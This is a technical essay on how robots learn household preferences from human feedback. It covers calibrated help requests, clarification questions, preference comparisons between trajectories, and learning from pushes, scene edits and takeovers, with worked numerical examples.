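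The model may have kept both the shelf and the dishwasher because the instruction was ambiguous, or because it failed to understand a clear one. The number of remaining options doesn't distinguish these cases. *Introspective planning*, a later method listed in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), tries to separate ambiguity from difficulty.

Equally good options also cause unnecessary questions here. If the person wants a soda, either the Coke or the Sprite may do. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to such cases by requiring the set to contain at least one acceptable option. But if both drinks remain in the set, the robot must still ask.

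### What the 90 percent covers

The guarantee is that the set will contain the right option in at least 90 percent of new situations. For the robot to complete 90 percent of its tasks, the person must also choose correctly, the text must describe the scene accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the action.

The 90 percent is an average over situations. If four in five decisions concern plates and one in five concerns mugs, the robot could reach 90 percent by keeping the right option every time for plates but only half the time for mugs. A household that cares most about its mugs would need to check the rate for mugs separately.

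The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 19 cases, an unlucky set can make the cut-off too strict. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, about one set in twelve would give a cut-off that keeps the right option less than 80 percent of the time. They used 400 cases and a more cautious calculation, which meets the target with 99 percent certainty. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

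Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If each of ten steps had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the right option, all ten would keep it in only 35 percent of runs. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration run by its worst step, so that the target applies to the whole task.

The guarantee may no longer hold if the environment changes, for example, if the robot moves to another household or the family starts giving shorter instructions. The argument about ranks requires new situations to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose the right option now has a probability below the old cut-off of 0.20 in 30 percent of situations. The robot will drop it in all of those, without any warning that the cut-off is out of date. Somebody has to collect new calibration cases.

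One sign of this in the log is that people often reject all the offered options. But the log records these rejections only when the robot asked. If only one option remained and it was wrong, the robot acted on it without asking, so an engineer needs the same random checks as with action requests.

### Question rates beside success rates

A robot's success rate means little unless we also know how often it asked for help. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) tested robots on recognising rooms. One method asked for help every time and was always right, but without help the success rate was about 12 percent.

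Ren and colleagues report both rates for a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75 percent. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that keeps the most probable options until their probabilities reach a set total. They chose that total so that both methods would plan equally well.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
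|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No questions | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, but the person could leave the robot alone in only 8 percent of runs. A person may have to help with most tasks even when the help rate per step is low. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal task descriptions, reports a test in which 95.15 percent of the translations were correct. The user helped with only 4.71 percent of steps, but 58 percent of the translations needed help.

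One way to reduce the number of questions is to train the language model with the cut-off in mind. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) recalculate the cut-off repeatedly during training and penalise the model when a wrong action passes it along with the right one. They compared this with ordinary training on the same simulated missions, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key in a small grid. Before either kind of training, the model asked at every step.

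| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Correct missions, ordinary training | Correct missions, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Ordinary training removed most of the questions, and CoFineLLM removed some of the rest. Both systems also succeeded much more often than their targets required. With a target of 85 percent, CoFineLLM completed 97 percent of its missions and asked questions roughly a tenth as often as it did with a target of 95 percent. Someone who needs 95 percent success could try a lower target and measure the result, but the guarantee would then cover only the lower success rate.

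Wang and colleagues also tried both models, without recalibrating, in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. At a target of 95 percent, CoFineLLM completed 98.1 percent of 80 missions correctly and asked at 6 percent of steps. This is encouraging, but the new grid was probably easier, since it had 15 squares instead of 36 and both models finished more missions there without asking. The guarantee is most likely to fail in a harder environment.

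### Robots that have no list of options

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It outputs numbers for the arm and gripper, so the robot has no short list of actions to offer the person. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) instead train a small additional network to estimate how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the expert, who supplies the movement just as they would for an action request.

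To set the threshold, the software runs complete calibration tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures. It accepts a threshold only if there are so few failures that the result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were the highest the user allows. Suppose that rate is 20 percent and there are 100 calibration tasks. With one candidate and a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting it, at most 13 tasks may fail. With ten candidates, the limit for each drops to 9, because every extra candidate is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The software then uses the accepted threshold that leads to the fewest questions.

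Liu and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks.

| Model | Success without help | Success with questions | Decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The success rate reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group, although the targets for the longest tasks were only 35 to 40 percent. When π₀-FAST asked just as often but at random moments, it succeeded 65.5 percent of the time. Most of its improvement therefore comes from choosing when to ask.

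The question rates are too high for household use, since a person who has to supply every other movement might as well steer the arm. On the longest tasks, π₀-FAST queried the expert at 66.3 percent of decisions and still failed more than half the time. The expert was another trained policy, which may have made mistakes of its own, so the results don't show how well people would do.

The robot can store the answers as examples to consult later. With π₀-FAST, the robot succeeded more often and asked less often over several rounds of this. But new examples change how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore run a fresh set of calibration tasks after each round. In simulation this takes only computing time, but on a real robot somebody would have to reset the kitchen for every run.

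### Clarifying the instruction

Sometimes the robot is unsure what to do because the person's instruction is ambiguous. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) gives the example "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs. Its system first decides whether the instruction is ambiguous. If it is, the system asks questions until it can write a clear instruction before it starts to move.

The difficulty is getting a model to notice the ambiguity. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models, which take in images and text, tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Asking for clarification made results more consistent and closer to what users wanted, though the system has not yet controlled a moving robot. According to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the system AskToAct learns to recognise ambiguity from requests with details deliberately left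 out. Another, ThinkAct, tries to infer the intended object from the scene and feedback.

Even a clear answer may not change what the robot does if the scene strongly suggests one action. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave vision-language-action models an empty instruction. In scenes that made the task obvious, one model still succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with the proper instruction. Another, π₀.₅, succeeded 31.6 percent of the time in those scenes and 5.8 percent in ambiguous ones.

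The robot must also be able to act on the answer. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. Giving the second kind while the robot was acting generally did not improve success, and frequent interventions substantially reduced it. A robot built on one of these vision-language-action models (VLAs) might usefully ask which mug the person wants, but asking whether to hold it by the handle could waste their time. An engineer can check this beforehand by running the same scene with each possible answer. If the robot moves the same way every time, it should not ask the question.

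## Learning which states and outcomes a person prefers

People can teach a robot without specifying any action. They can give a state preference, for example by calling the kitchen tidy, or they can watch two whole movements, called trajectories, and say which they like better.

### Learning what counts as tidy

Mason and Lopes tested their tidying robot on real hardware in *Robot Self-Initiative and Personalization by Learning through Repeated Interactions*. *Learning Users' and Personality-Gender Preferences in Close Human-Robot Interaction* (Cruz-Maya and Tapus, 2017) describes the test as room cleaning in a simplified world, where a small robot carried blocks to the positions users wanted.

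They also name the method that let the robot generalise from one arrangement to another, beta regression. It estimates a probability from examples that are only successes or failures, a problem that Montesano and Lopes (2009), in *Active learning for constrained regression using kernel beta regression models*, had studied before. In a simple kernel version, each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the new case:

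p = (1 + Σ kᵢyᵢ) / (2 + Σ kᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the user approved of example i and 0 if not, and kᵢ is its similarity to the new case, from 0 to 1. If the user has called the room tidy three times with the mug on the shelf, the probability p that the mug belongs there is 4/5, or 0.8. For a cup with a similarity of 0.5 to the mug, the same three examples give 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. For a teapot that resembles nothing the robot has seen, p is 0.5, the same as with no evidence.

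Conflicting evidence can also produce a probability of 0.5, as when ten approvals and ten objections give 11/22. The method can distinguish this case from the teapot because it keeps a distribution over p, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for the teapot and 0.10 for the disputed object. The robot should ask about the teapot. Conflicting answers about the disputed object may indicate a missing input, as they can with action requests.

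A robot that learns this way has to learn each new user's preferences from scratch. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) instead trained a neural network on scenes that 75 people had arranged. The network converts a new person's arrangement of a scene into a short list of numbers that represents their taste, which it can then use to arrange other objects for them. It also uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings, to place objects it has not seen before.

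### Acting without being told

Whether the robot should move the mug to the shelf unasked depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on the probability p that the mug belongs there. Suppose a correct move is worth 1 to the household and a wrong one is worth −4, because somebody has to find the mug and put it back. The expected value of moving it is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8. By the formula above, p passes this threshold with the user's fourth approval, when it reaches 0.83.

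If the robot can ask first, it should wait longer before acting unasked. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 0.2. Asking, then moving the mug only after a "yes", has an expected value of p − 0.2, where p is the probability of a "yes". This is better than acting unasked until p exceeds 0.95, which takes 19 approvals without an objection. If p is below 0.2, the robot should neither act nor ask.

Mason and Lopes evaluated their robot on user acceptability and interaction efficiency, which can conflict. A robot that starts acting unasked after four approvals needs fewer commands than one that waits for 19, but if its estimate of 0.83 is right, about one in six of its first unasked actions will be wrong. Evaluations should therefore count how often users undo the robot's actions as well as how many commands they give.

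The benefit of an action the person didn't ask for also depends on what they would have done otherwise. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) compares what happens with and without the robot, and defines the value of the robot's presence as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of the goals reached and ΔC is the change in the cost to the person of their own actions. If the person would have put the mug away anyway, ΔV is 0 and the robot only saves them the effort. If they would have left it for days, or if they use the free time to do something they value, ΔV is positive. The cost also takes into account how much the person enjoys the action, so a robot that waters the plants for a keen gardener may do harm even though the plants end up in the preferred state.

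When asked, users say whether and when they want a robot to do a task, which it could not learn from their preferred states alone. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a person who likes watering plants but is usually too busy, so the robot should do it on weekdays and only remind them at weekends. Another user wants the robot to fold the laundry, but to wait if they are standing near the closet, where there is little space. A third never wants it to operate the stove. The system sorts this feedback into four responses: do the task now, do it later, remind the user, or leave it alone.

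### What a preferred state leaves open

Letting the robot choose its method helps a teacher who can't demonstrate the task, for example because they can't reach a shelf or don't know how to control a robot arm. It also lets the robot use a route that suits its body. A person would lift a mug over a kettle, while a robot with a short arm may do better to drive around the counter.

The same freedom can cause trouble, because the mug ends up on the shelf whether the robot carries it upright or spills tea over a laptop on the way. Parking a home robot is a simple example of the problem. In *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026), users mark good and bad places for Amazon's Astro robot on a map. The marks record preferences about states, not routes, so a robot guided only by them might drive through a children's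 game to reach a good spot.

A robot can infer some of people's unstated preferences from the state of their home. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot in a room with a clean floor. If the residents wanted the floor dirty, they would have made it dirty, and if they didn't care, somebody would have walked in with dirty shoes by now. The clean floor is therefore evidence that they want it clean, so the robot should not track mud across it. The article first describes tests of this reasoning in small grid worlds, where the robot knows the consequences of every action but has the wrong reward function. The reasoning is weaker for things that stay intact without effort, such as an old vase in a quiet corner, which would be unbroken whether or not anyone cared about it.

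An engineer can also rule out unacceptable methods in advance. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) separates the constraints that every plan must satisfy from the preferences that the robot learns over time. The robot personalises its behaviour only within the set of plans that satisfy all the constraints, which the paper calls a null space. If one constraint is that a full mug stays upright, misleading feedback about speed can't teach the robot to tip it. The drawback is that the robot can't learn a preference that the constraints exclude. A robot that must stay a metre away from people will never hand anyone a mug, even if they clearly ask for it.

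When a few settings determine how a robot performs an action, people can choose those settings directly. Cruz-Maya and Tapus let 16 participants adjust how a Pepper robot greeted them. On three different days, each participant used voice commands to choose one of five values for each of three settings: the robot's distance, the size of its wave and the speed of its wave. The robot stored each person's settings. It also built up a memory for each combination of gender and introversion or extroversion, which it used to greet strangers. New participants preferred this greeting to preset ones based on theories of personality, except introverted women, who showed no significant preference.

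With 16 people and four combinations, each group memory came from about four people. The software also predicts a stranger's preference by averaging the remembered values. If half of a group wants the robot to stop at 0.4 metres and the other half at 1.2, the robot will stop at 0.8, a distance nobody chose. In a group memory, a value that a user does not choose loses 5 percent of its strength with each update, so a setting that nobody chooses any more takes 14 updates to lose half its strength.

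### Comparing whole movements

People can often recognise a movement they like even when they can't describe it as settings, so the robot can show them two trajectories and ask which is better. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) recommends comparisons because people often give poor demonstrations. For example, a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control. He applies comparisons to simulated driving, home robots and leg exoskeletons.

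To learn from a comparison, the robot describes each trajectory ξ with features φᵢ(ξ), such as its duration, and assumes that the person's reward for it is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights w are unknown, so each hypothesis is a set of weights. When the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule give

P(w | A preferred) ∝ P(w) / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

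where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

A robot is carrying a full mug past a laptop, and two hypotheses about its owner are equally likely. Under both, each extra second lowers a route's value by 0.25. Under "careful", every extra 10 centimetres between the mug and the laptop raises the value by 0.4, while under "hurried" the distance doesn't matter. The robot shows two routes, and the longer one takes 4 seconds more and stays 50 centimetres farther from the laptop. The longer route is therefore better by 2 − 1 = 1 for a careful owner and worse by 1 for a hurried one.

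If the owner picks the longer route, the probability of "careful" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.84, so the answer supplies 0.16 bits of information. The opposite answer would supply the same amount. If both differences between the routes were three times as large, the rewards would differ by 3 in either direction, and one answer would move the probability to 0.95 and supply about 0.72 bits.

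Each answer at a difference of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e, and each answer at a difference of 3 multiplies it by e³. Three answers that all favour "careful" on the first pair are therefore as strong as one such answer on the second. But by the softmax rule, an owner who sees the first pair twice will give the same answer only 61 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the second pair. An engineer can estimate the scale of the rule by showing a few pairs twice, with the order reversed, and checking how often the answers match, though people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

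The rule also underestimates careless errors. It predicts that someone will almost never choose wrongly when the rewards differ by 10, so a single bored click on such a pair would multiply the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by about 22,000. If the software instead assumes that people answer one question in ten at random, the same click multiplies those odds by only 19. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag focus on this problem and count the expert's lack of interest as a source of noise alongside mistakes.

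Some methods don't allow for human error. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), the robot rules out every reward function that is inconsistent with the person's choices. The robot learns quickly if the person makes no mistakes, but a single mistake permanently rules out the correct reward function. The paper applies this method to a person who specifies constraints on a robot's behaviour without knowing how strict they should be. The robot shows the person alternative paths and learns from their choices how much each constraint matters. For example, a warehouse manager who has marked an area as "avoid" might still accept a path through it that saves five minutes.

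### Choosing the pair to show

One comparison gives little information, so the choice of pair matters. Dorsa Sadigh, Bıyık's adviser, and her colleagues first chose pairs by volume removal. Every answer lowers the probability of the hypotheses that did not predict it, and the volume it removes is the total probability lost before rescaling. The software looks for the pair that maximizes the volume removed by whichever answer removes less. *PARAssist* (2026) describes related work in which a robot learned a preferred driving style from a person's choices between candidate trajectories. *Improving User Specifications* mentions an early test of the approach in simulation and with ten people.

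Volume removal can give its highest score to a useless question. An answer with probability P removes a volume of 1 − P, and the question's score is the volume removed by the less productive answer. With two possible answers, the score is therefore highest, at 0.5, when both are equally likely. Two identical trajectories reach this score because the person can only guess between them, but the guess reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

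Bıyık's thesis therefore also chooses pairs by information gain, or mutual information:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H stands for entropy. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the hypotheses. So the robot looks for a question that it can't answer but the person can. The table applies both criteria to routes for the full mug, with the same two hypotheses as before.

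| How the second route differs from the first | Its advantage if careful | Its advantage if hurried | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4 s longer, 50 cm farther from the laptop | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| 12 s longer, 150 cm farther | 3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| 4 s longer, 100 cm farther | 3 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.41 bits |
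| 12 s longer, same distance | −3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly rejects the last pair, where both hypotheses predict the same answer. But it can't distinguish between the first three, and it ranks two identical routes above the fourth pair, which would teach the robot a lot. A programmer can exclude identical routes by requiring a minimum difference between the two. That still leaves pairs that look different but are equally good to the person, such as two detours of the same length around opposite sides of the table.

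Like the entropy method for action requests, information gain treats all knowledge about the weights as equally useful. Akrour and colleagues instead choose which behaviours to show by their expected utility of selection, which is higher when the behaviour the person picks is likely to be good. A robot that uses this criterion spends less time on precise questions about movements it would never make.

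Calculating the best pair after every answer also keeps the person waiting. Bıyık's thesis includes methods that select a batch of pairs at once. The pairs in a batch may all pose nearly the same question, because they are chosen before the person answers any of them. One of his methods reduces this repetition by using determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets whose members differ.

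### Answers that say more than "this one"

If the person finds both trajectories equally good, a forced choice makes them invent a preference. The option "about equal" avoids this and can tell the robot something. Consider two equally fast routes, one of which stays 75 centimetres farther from the laptop. A careful owner values it at 3 more than the other, and a hurried owner doesn't mind either way. One common model adds a threshold δ to the softmax rule, the size of difference that people start to notice:

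P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

P(B) has the same form with A and B exchanged, and "about equal" has the remaining probability. With δ = 1, a hurried owner says "about equal" 46 percent of the time and a careful one 10 percent, so hearing it would raise the probability of "hurried" from 0.5 to 0.82. On average, the answer provides 0.31 bits when "about equal" is an option and 0.21 bits when it isn't.

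With scale feedback, the person moves a slider to show how much better one trajectory is than another. This helps distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same choice. Suppose the safer route is better by 1 under one hypothesis and by 3 under the other. If the person only picks the safer route, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.57. If they set the slider to 3, and slider settings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, that probability rises to 0.88.

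The extra information depends on how people use the slider. An owner who never moves it more than a third of the way might set it to 1 when the true difference is 3, and the robot would then become 88 percent certain of the wrong hypothesis. A plain choice of the safer route would have been weaker evidence, but it would have favored the correct hypothesis. The software therefore has to learn each person's range from several answers before it relies on the exact settings.

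The robot can also show more than two trajectories. Picking the best of four supplies at most 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for picking the better of two. Ranking all four supplies up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. But the person has to watch and remember four movements, so a fair comparison would count bits per minute of their time.

When several people teach one robot, rankings can also reveal groups with different preferences that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half a household ranks three routes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If the robot pools pairwise answers without recording who gave them, every pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference. With full rankings, the robot receives only two of the six possible orders, so it can tell that there are two groups. Bıyık's thesis uses ranking queries to learn several reward functions at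 once from such data.

### Features that match what people care about

A robot can only learn preferences about the features it uses, however well it chooses its questions. If an owner always prefers the trajectory that leaves the mug's handle facing outwards, and no feature describes the handle, their answers will look random. The robot may then infer that the owner is careless. Worse, if the handle happened to face outwards on the slower trajectories, the robot will infer that the owner prefers it to move slowly.

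A simple test is to set some comparisons aside and have the robot predict them. Random guessing would get about 10 of 20 right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the robot has learned something. If the predictions fail but the person answers repeated pairs consistently, the features are probably at fault.

Engineers can write features by hand or let a neural network find them, but a network trained only to compress recordings of the robot gets no information about which details matter to people. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) gets this information from what people do when they customise a robot. While looking for a signal they like, they try some options and ignore others. The method assumes the options they try are more relevant to them and learns features that separate these from the ones they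 ignore. This takes no extra effort from people, because they would browse the options anyway.

Twenty-five people supplied the exploratory actions, and 42 others tested the resulting features, which worked better for learning the testers' preferences than features learned without human data. Since the features worked for a new group, they were not just a record of the first group's habits. But both groups were choosing signals for a robot. Learning such features for carrying mugs would require people to explore ways of carrying them, which takes longer than clicking through icons and can break mugs.

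### Comparisons answered by a model

A vision-language model can compare outcomes instead of a person. The software gives the model two camera images and a description of the goal, has it choose the image closer to the goal, and trains a reward function on the choices. At 10 seconds per comparison, a person would need almost 14 hours to make 5,000 choices. A model can make them overnight, which makes it practical to train a neural network as the reward function instead of estimating a few weights.

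The model has learned what people generally prefer. It can probably tell that an upright mug is better than one lying on its side, but it can't learn the household's rule from the two images. If the model favours the dishwasher whenever it sees a used mug, 5,000 answers will make the robot nearly certain of a rule that this household doesn't have. Collecting more answers doesn't correct the model's bias, because the bias appears in all of them, whereas ordinary human mistakes partly cancel out.

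Packing involves questions of both physics and taste. A model or simulator may judge well whether the eggs will break under the tins, but, as *Pack It My Way* points out, the physical scene doesn't reveal whether someone wants their snacks on top. Only the person can supply that preference, although a model can help generalize from what they say. *PARAssist* mentions a household robot for which a language model inferred general sorting rules from written examples of the user's preferences. If a person writes that white shirts go in the drawer and dark shirts in the closet, the model can apply the pattern to socks.

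Before relying on a model's answers, an engineer can have the person and the model judge the same 50 pairs. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 45 pairs have an obvious answer and five concern the household's own rules, a model that gets only those five wrong still agrees with the person 90 percent of the time. The engineer should count agreement on those five separately, and the robot should ask the person questions of that kind.

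## Learning from review sessions, corrections and takeovers

When a person compares two movements, the robot learns which one they prefer, but not where the other one went wrong. A teacher who reviews a recording can point to the exact moment of the mistake. A teacher who steps in while the robot is moving can also show it what to do instead, but has to react in time.

### Marking actions in a recording

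In the strategy game that Judah and colleagues used, the learner practised battles alone, and a person then went through a recording and marked actions as good or bad. After each review, the software looked for the policy parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = λU(θ) − (1 − λ)L(θ)

U(θ) is the policy's estimated return, based on the practice battles. L(θ) is a loss that grows as the policy departs from the teacher's marks, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between U and L. The software estimates U for a policy it has never run by reusing old battles, giving more weight to those the new policy would be likely to produce.

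A state can have several good actions, and the policy only has to choose one. In its simplest form, the loss for a state is therefore −ln p, where p is the total probability the policy gives to the good actions. Because people mark only some of the actions, the full method averages this loss over the sets of good actions that the marks could indicate.

Suppose one policy for the mug robot always clears the counter, so U is 1, but only half the time chooses an action the teacher marked as good, so L is 0.69. Another policy clears the counter in 80 percent of runs and follows the teacher's marks 90 percent of the time, so U is 0.8 and L is 0.11. With λ = 0.5, the policies score 0.15 and 0.35, and the robot adopts the second. When λ is above about 0.75, the first policy scores higher. An engineer who sets λ by testing which policy earns the most task reward will tend to choose a high value,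 and the robot may then fail to follow the household's rule.

Ten people tried the system, six of them with a computer science background. Each spent 30 minutes training a learner that used only their marks and 60 minutes training one that also practised. The score was the difference in remaining health between the two armies. Nine people reached a score of 50 or more with marks alone, and six did so with marks and practice. A learner that only practised never got much beyond 12. Adding practice did not help these users. They had to wait while the learner practised, and the resulting policy sometimes seemed to ignore their advice. When the researchers later gave the system the recorded marks and more time to practise, practice improved the results.

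Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007), in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, used a simpler method. Their simulated robot had to intercept a ball and always copied the demonstration nearest to its current state. The teacher flagged the parts of a run that went poorly, and the software increased the calculated distance to the demonstrations responsible. For example, if the nearest demonstration was at a distance of 2 and the next at 2.1, a 10 percent increase would move the first to 2.2, and the robot would copy the second next time. This feedback made the robot more successful and more efficient, but the method can only help if a better demonstration has already been recorded.

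The survey by Lopes and Montesano also lists *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner* (Korupolu, Sivamurugan and Ravindran, 2012) under practice and feedback sessions. The paper treats a teacher's occasional input as an instruction, which can give the right decision in a state or point out a regularity among states. "Ignore the colour of the mug" would point out a regularity, and it applies to many more states than feedback on one action.

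A review takes about as long as the recording unless the teacher skips parts of it. Because it happens after the robot has acted, it can't prevent damage during the recorded attempt, such as a dropped mug.

### Pushing the arm onto a better path

A person standing next to a robot arm can push it while it moves. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, use such a push as evidence about what the person wants. The software first bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features φ of the two paths and changes the weights w of the robot's reward:

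w ← w + α [φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

Suppose the robot is carrying a full mug past a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. The new path is 20 centimetres farther from the laptop, takes a second longer and runs 10 centimetres closer to the edge of the table. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

| Feature | Old weight | Change in the feature | New weight |
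|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop, in steps of 10 cm | 0 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Duration, in seconds | −0.25 | +1 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the table edge, in steps of 10 cm | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

The corrected path was worth 0.25 less than the planned one under the old weights and is worth 0.35 more under the new ones, so the robot will take it without another push. But the new weights also give time less importance and favor the edge of the table, neither of which the owner intended. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses almost the same scene to explain why pushes are ambiguous.

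Earlier methods tried to limit the damage. One updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight for the laptop would rise to 0.2 and the others would stay the same. But the result depends on the units. If the software measured the distance from the table edge in centimetres, that feature would have changed by 10 and the robot would learn only about the edge. Another method estimates how well the known features explain a push. If the owner was protecting something that no feature describes, such as a sleeping cat, the robot can then detect that its features don't explain the push.

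The size of the update also depends on when and how hard the owner pushes. If the owner reacts when the arm is halfway past the laptop, the push may add only 10 centimetres to the average distance, and the weight for the laptop rises by 0.1 instead of 0.2. A startled owner who shoves the arm 50 centimetres away raises the weight by 0.5, even if their preference is no stronger.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

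Ngui and colleagues propose that people correct the robot by changing the scene. The robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges objects until the movement is acceptable. In the example, the owner would slide the laptop 20 centimetres away from the path. The movement's duration and distance from the table edge stay the same, so only the weight for the laptop changes.

The researchers tested the idea on learning a feature, a map of where the arm should not go, and built a virtual scene in which the user can also swap an empty cup for a full one. In the most informative test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. None of the four learning programs learned from robot movements that only the laptop mattered. When they were taught by moving the laptop instead, a program that used the gripper's position relative to each object separately came close to the correct map. Two programs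 based on graphs of the whole scene marked too large an area, and the fourth, an existing method, couldn't connect the feature with the laptop at all.

Ngui and colleagues created all the lessons themselves and have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether people would choose to teach this way. In a real kitchen, the robot would also have to tell whether the owner moved the laptop to teach it something or to use the laptop. Scene changes can't express preferences about how the robot moves, such as its speed, so it would still need to accept pushes.

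### Four readings of a takeover

With a takeover, the teacher stops the robot and steers it by remote control, often to the end of the task. Robot systems interpret this in four ways:

- The teacher's actions are a demonstration to copy.
- The robot's last steps before the takeover were probably bad.
- The steps that the teacher left alone were acceptable.
- The teacher's path is better than the one the robot had planned.

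Suppose the robot turns towards the laptop 4 seconds into a run. The teacher takes over at 5 seconds, fumbles with the controls until 6, and puts the mug on the shelf at 9. A robot that copies everything will store the second of fumbling beside the laptop as good behaviour. A robot that penalises the last half second before the takeover will miss the turn, which came earlier. If it also treats everything before that half second as approved, it will record the turn as acceptable. A robot that compares its planned path with the teacher's will start comparing only after the turn, so it will learn how to get away from a laptop but not how to avoid one.

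An over-cautious teacher causes different errors. Suppose the robot would have passed the laptop at a safe distance, but the teacher took over anyway.

| Reading | If the teacher is late | If the teacher is clumsy | If the teacher is over-cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to copy | Robot learns to recover but not to avoid the mistake | Robot copies the fumbling | Robot copies an unnecessary detour |
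| Evidence against the last steps | Penalty misses the mistake | No direct effect | Robot avoids good actions |
| Approval of what came before | Mistake counts as approved | No direct effect | Fewer good steps count as approved |
| Preference for the new path | Comparison starts after the mistake | Robot may prefer a worse path | Robot rejects a safe path |

Because a teacher may react late, some systems ignore the steps just before a takeover. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Sirius, which gives a fixed number of steps before each takeover zero weight when the robot learns by copying. This prevents the robot from copying its own mistake if those steps last longer than the teacher's delay. An engineer can measure that delay by staging some obvious mistakes and timing the teacher's response.

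Whether a robot should treat a lack of interruption as approval depends on whether the teacher was watching. Suppose an attentive teacher interrupts 80 percent of bad movements and 5 percent of good ones. If good and bad movements are equally likely, an uninterrupted movement has an 83 percent chance of being good. If the teacher looks away half the time, that chance falls to 62 percent. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* cites work by Spencer and colleagues that uses both interventions and their absence to estimate how good the robot's actions are. A household robot that learns this way needs some sign of the teacher's attention, such as whether they are in the room.

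### What the timing and the content reveal

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* examined the timing and the content of takeovers separately. It used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The software turned each correction into comparisons between moments and trained neural networks to assign values consistent with those comparisons.

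To learn from the content of a correction, the software matched the corrected path with the robot's planned path at 30 points and assumed that the corrected path was better at each one. To learn from its timing, the software assumed that the robot's behaviour got worse at each moment until the person took over. Assuming instead that the behaviour first improved and then deteriorated gave poorer results.

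The researchers then used these values in two tests. In the first, the software had to infer which position in a grid the person wanted the object to be in. In the second, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person would take over.

| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the correction | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
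| Timing of the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 s |

The error for the goal measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, with 0 for a perfect match. The figures come from the stage at which the researchers chose their settings. In the final comparison, they combined the two sources. The combined model inferred the goal significantly better than three of the other five models, but not significantly better than either of the two in the table. The timing of a takeover may therefore reveal almost as much about the goal as its content does. The combined model worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

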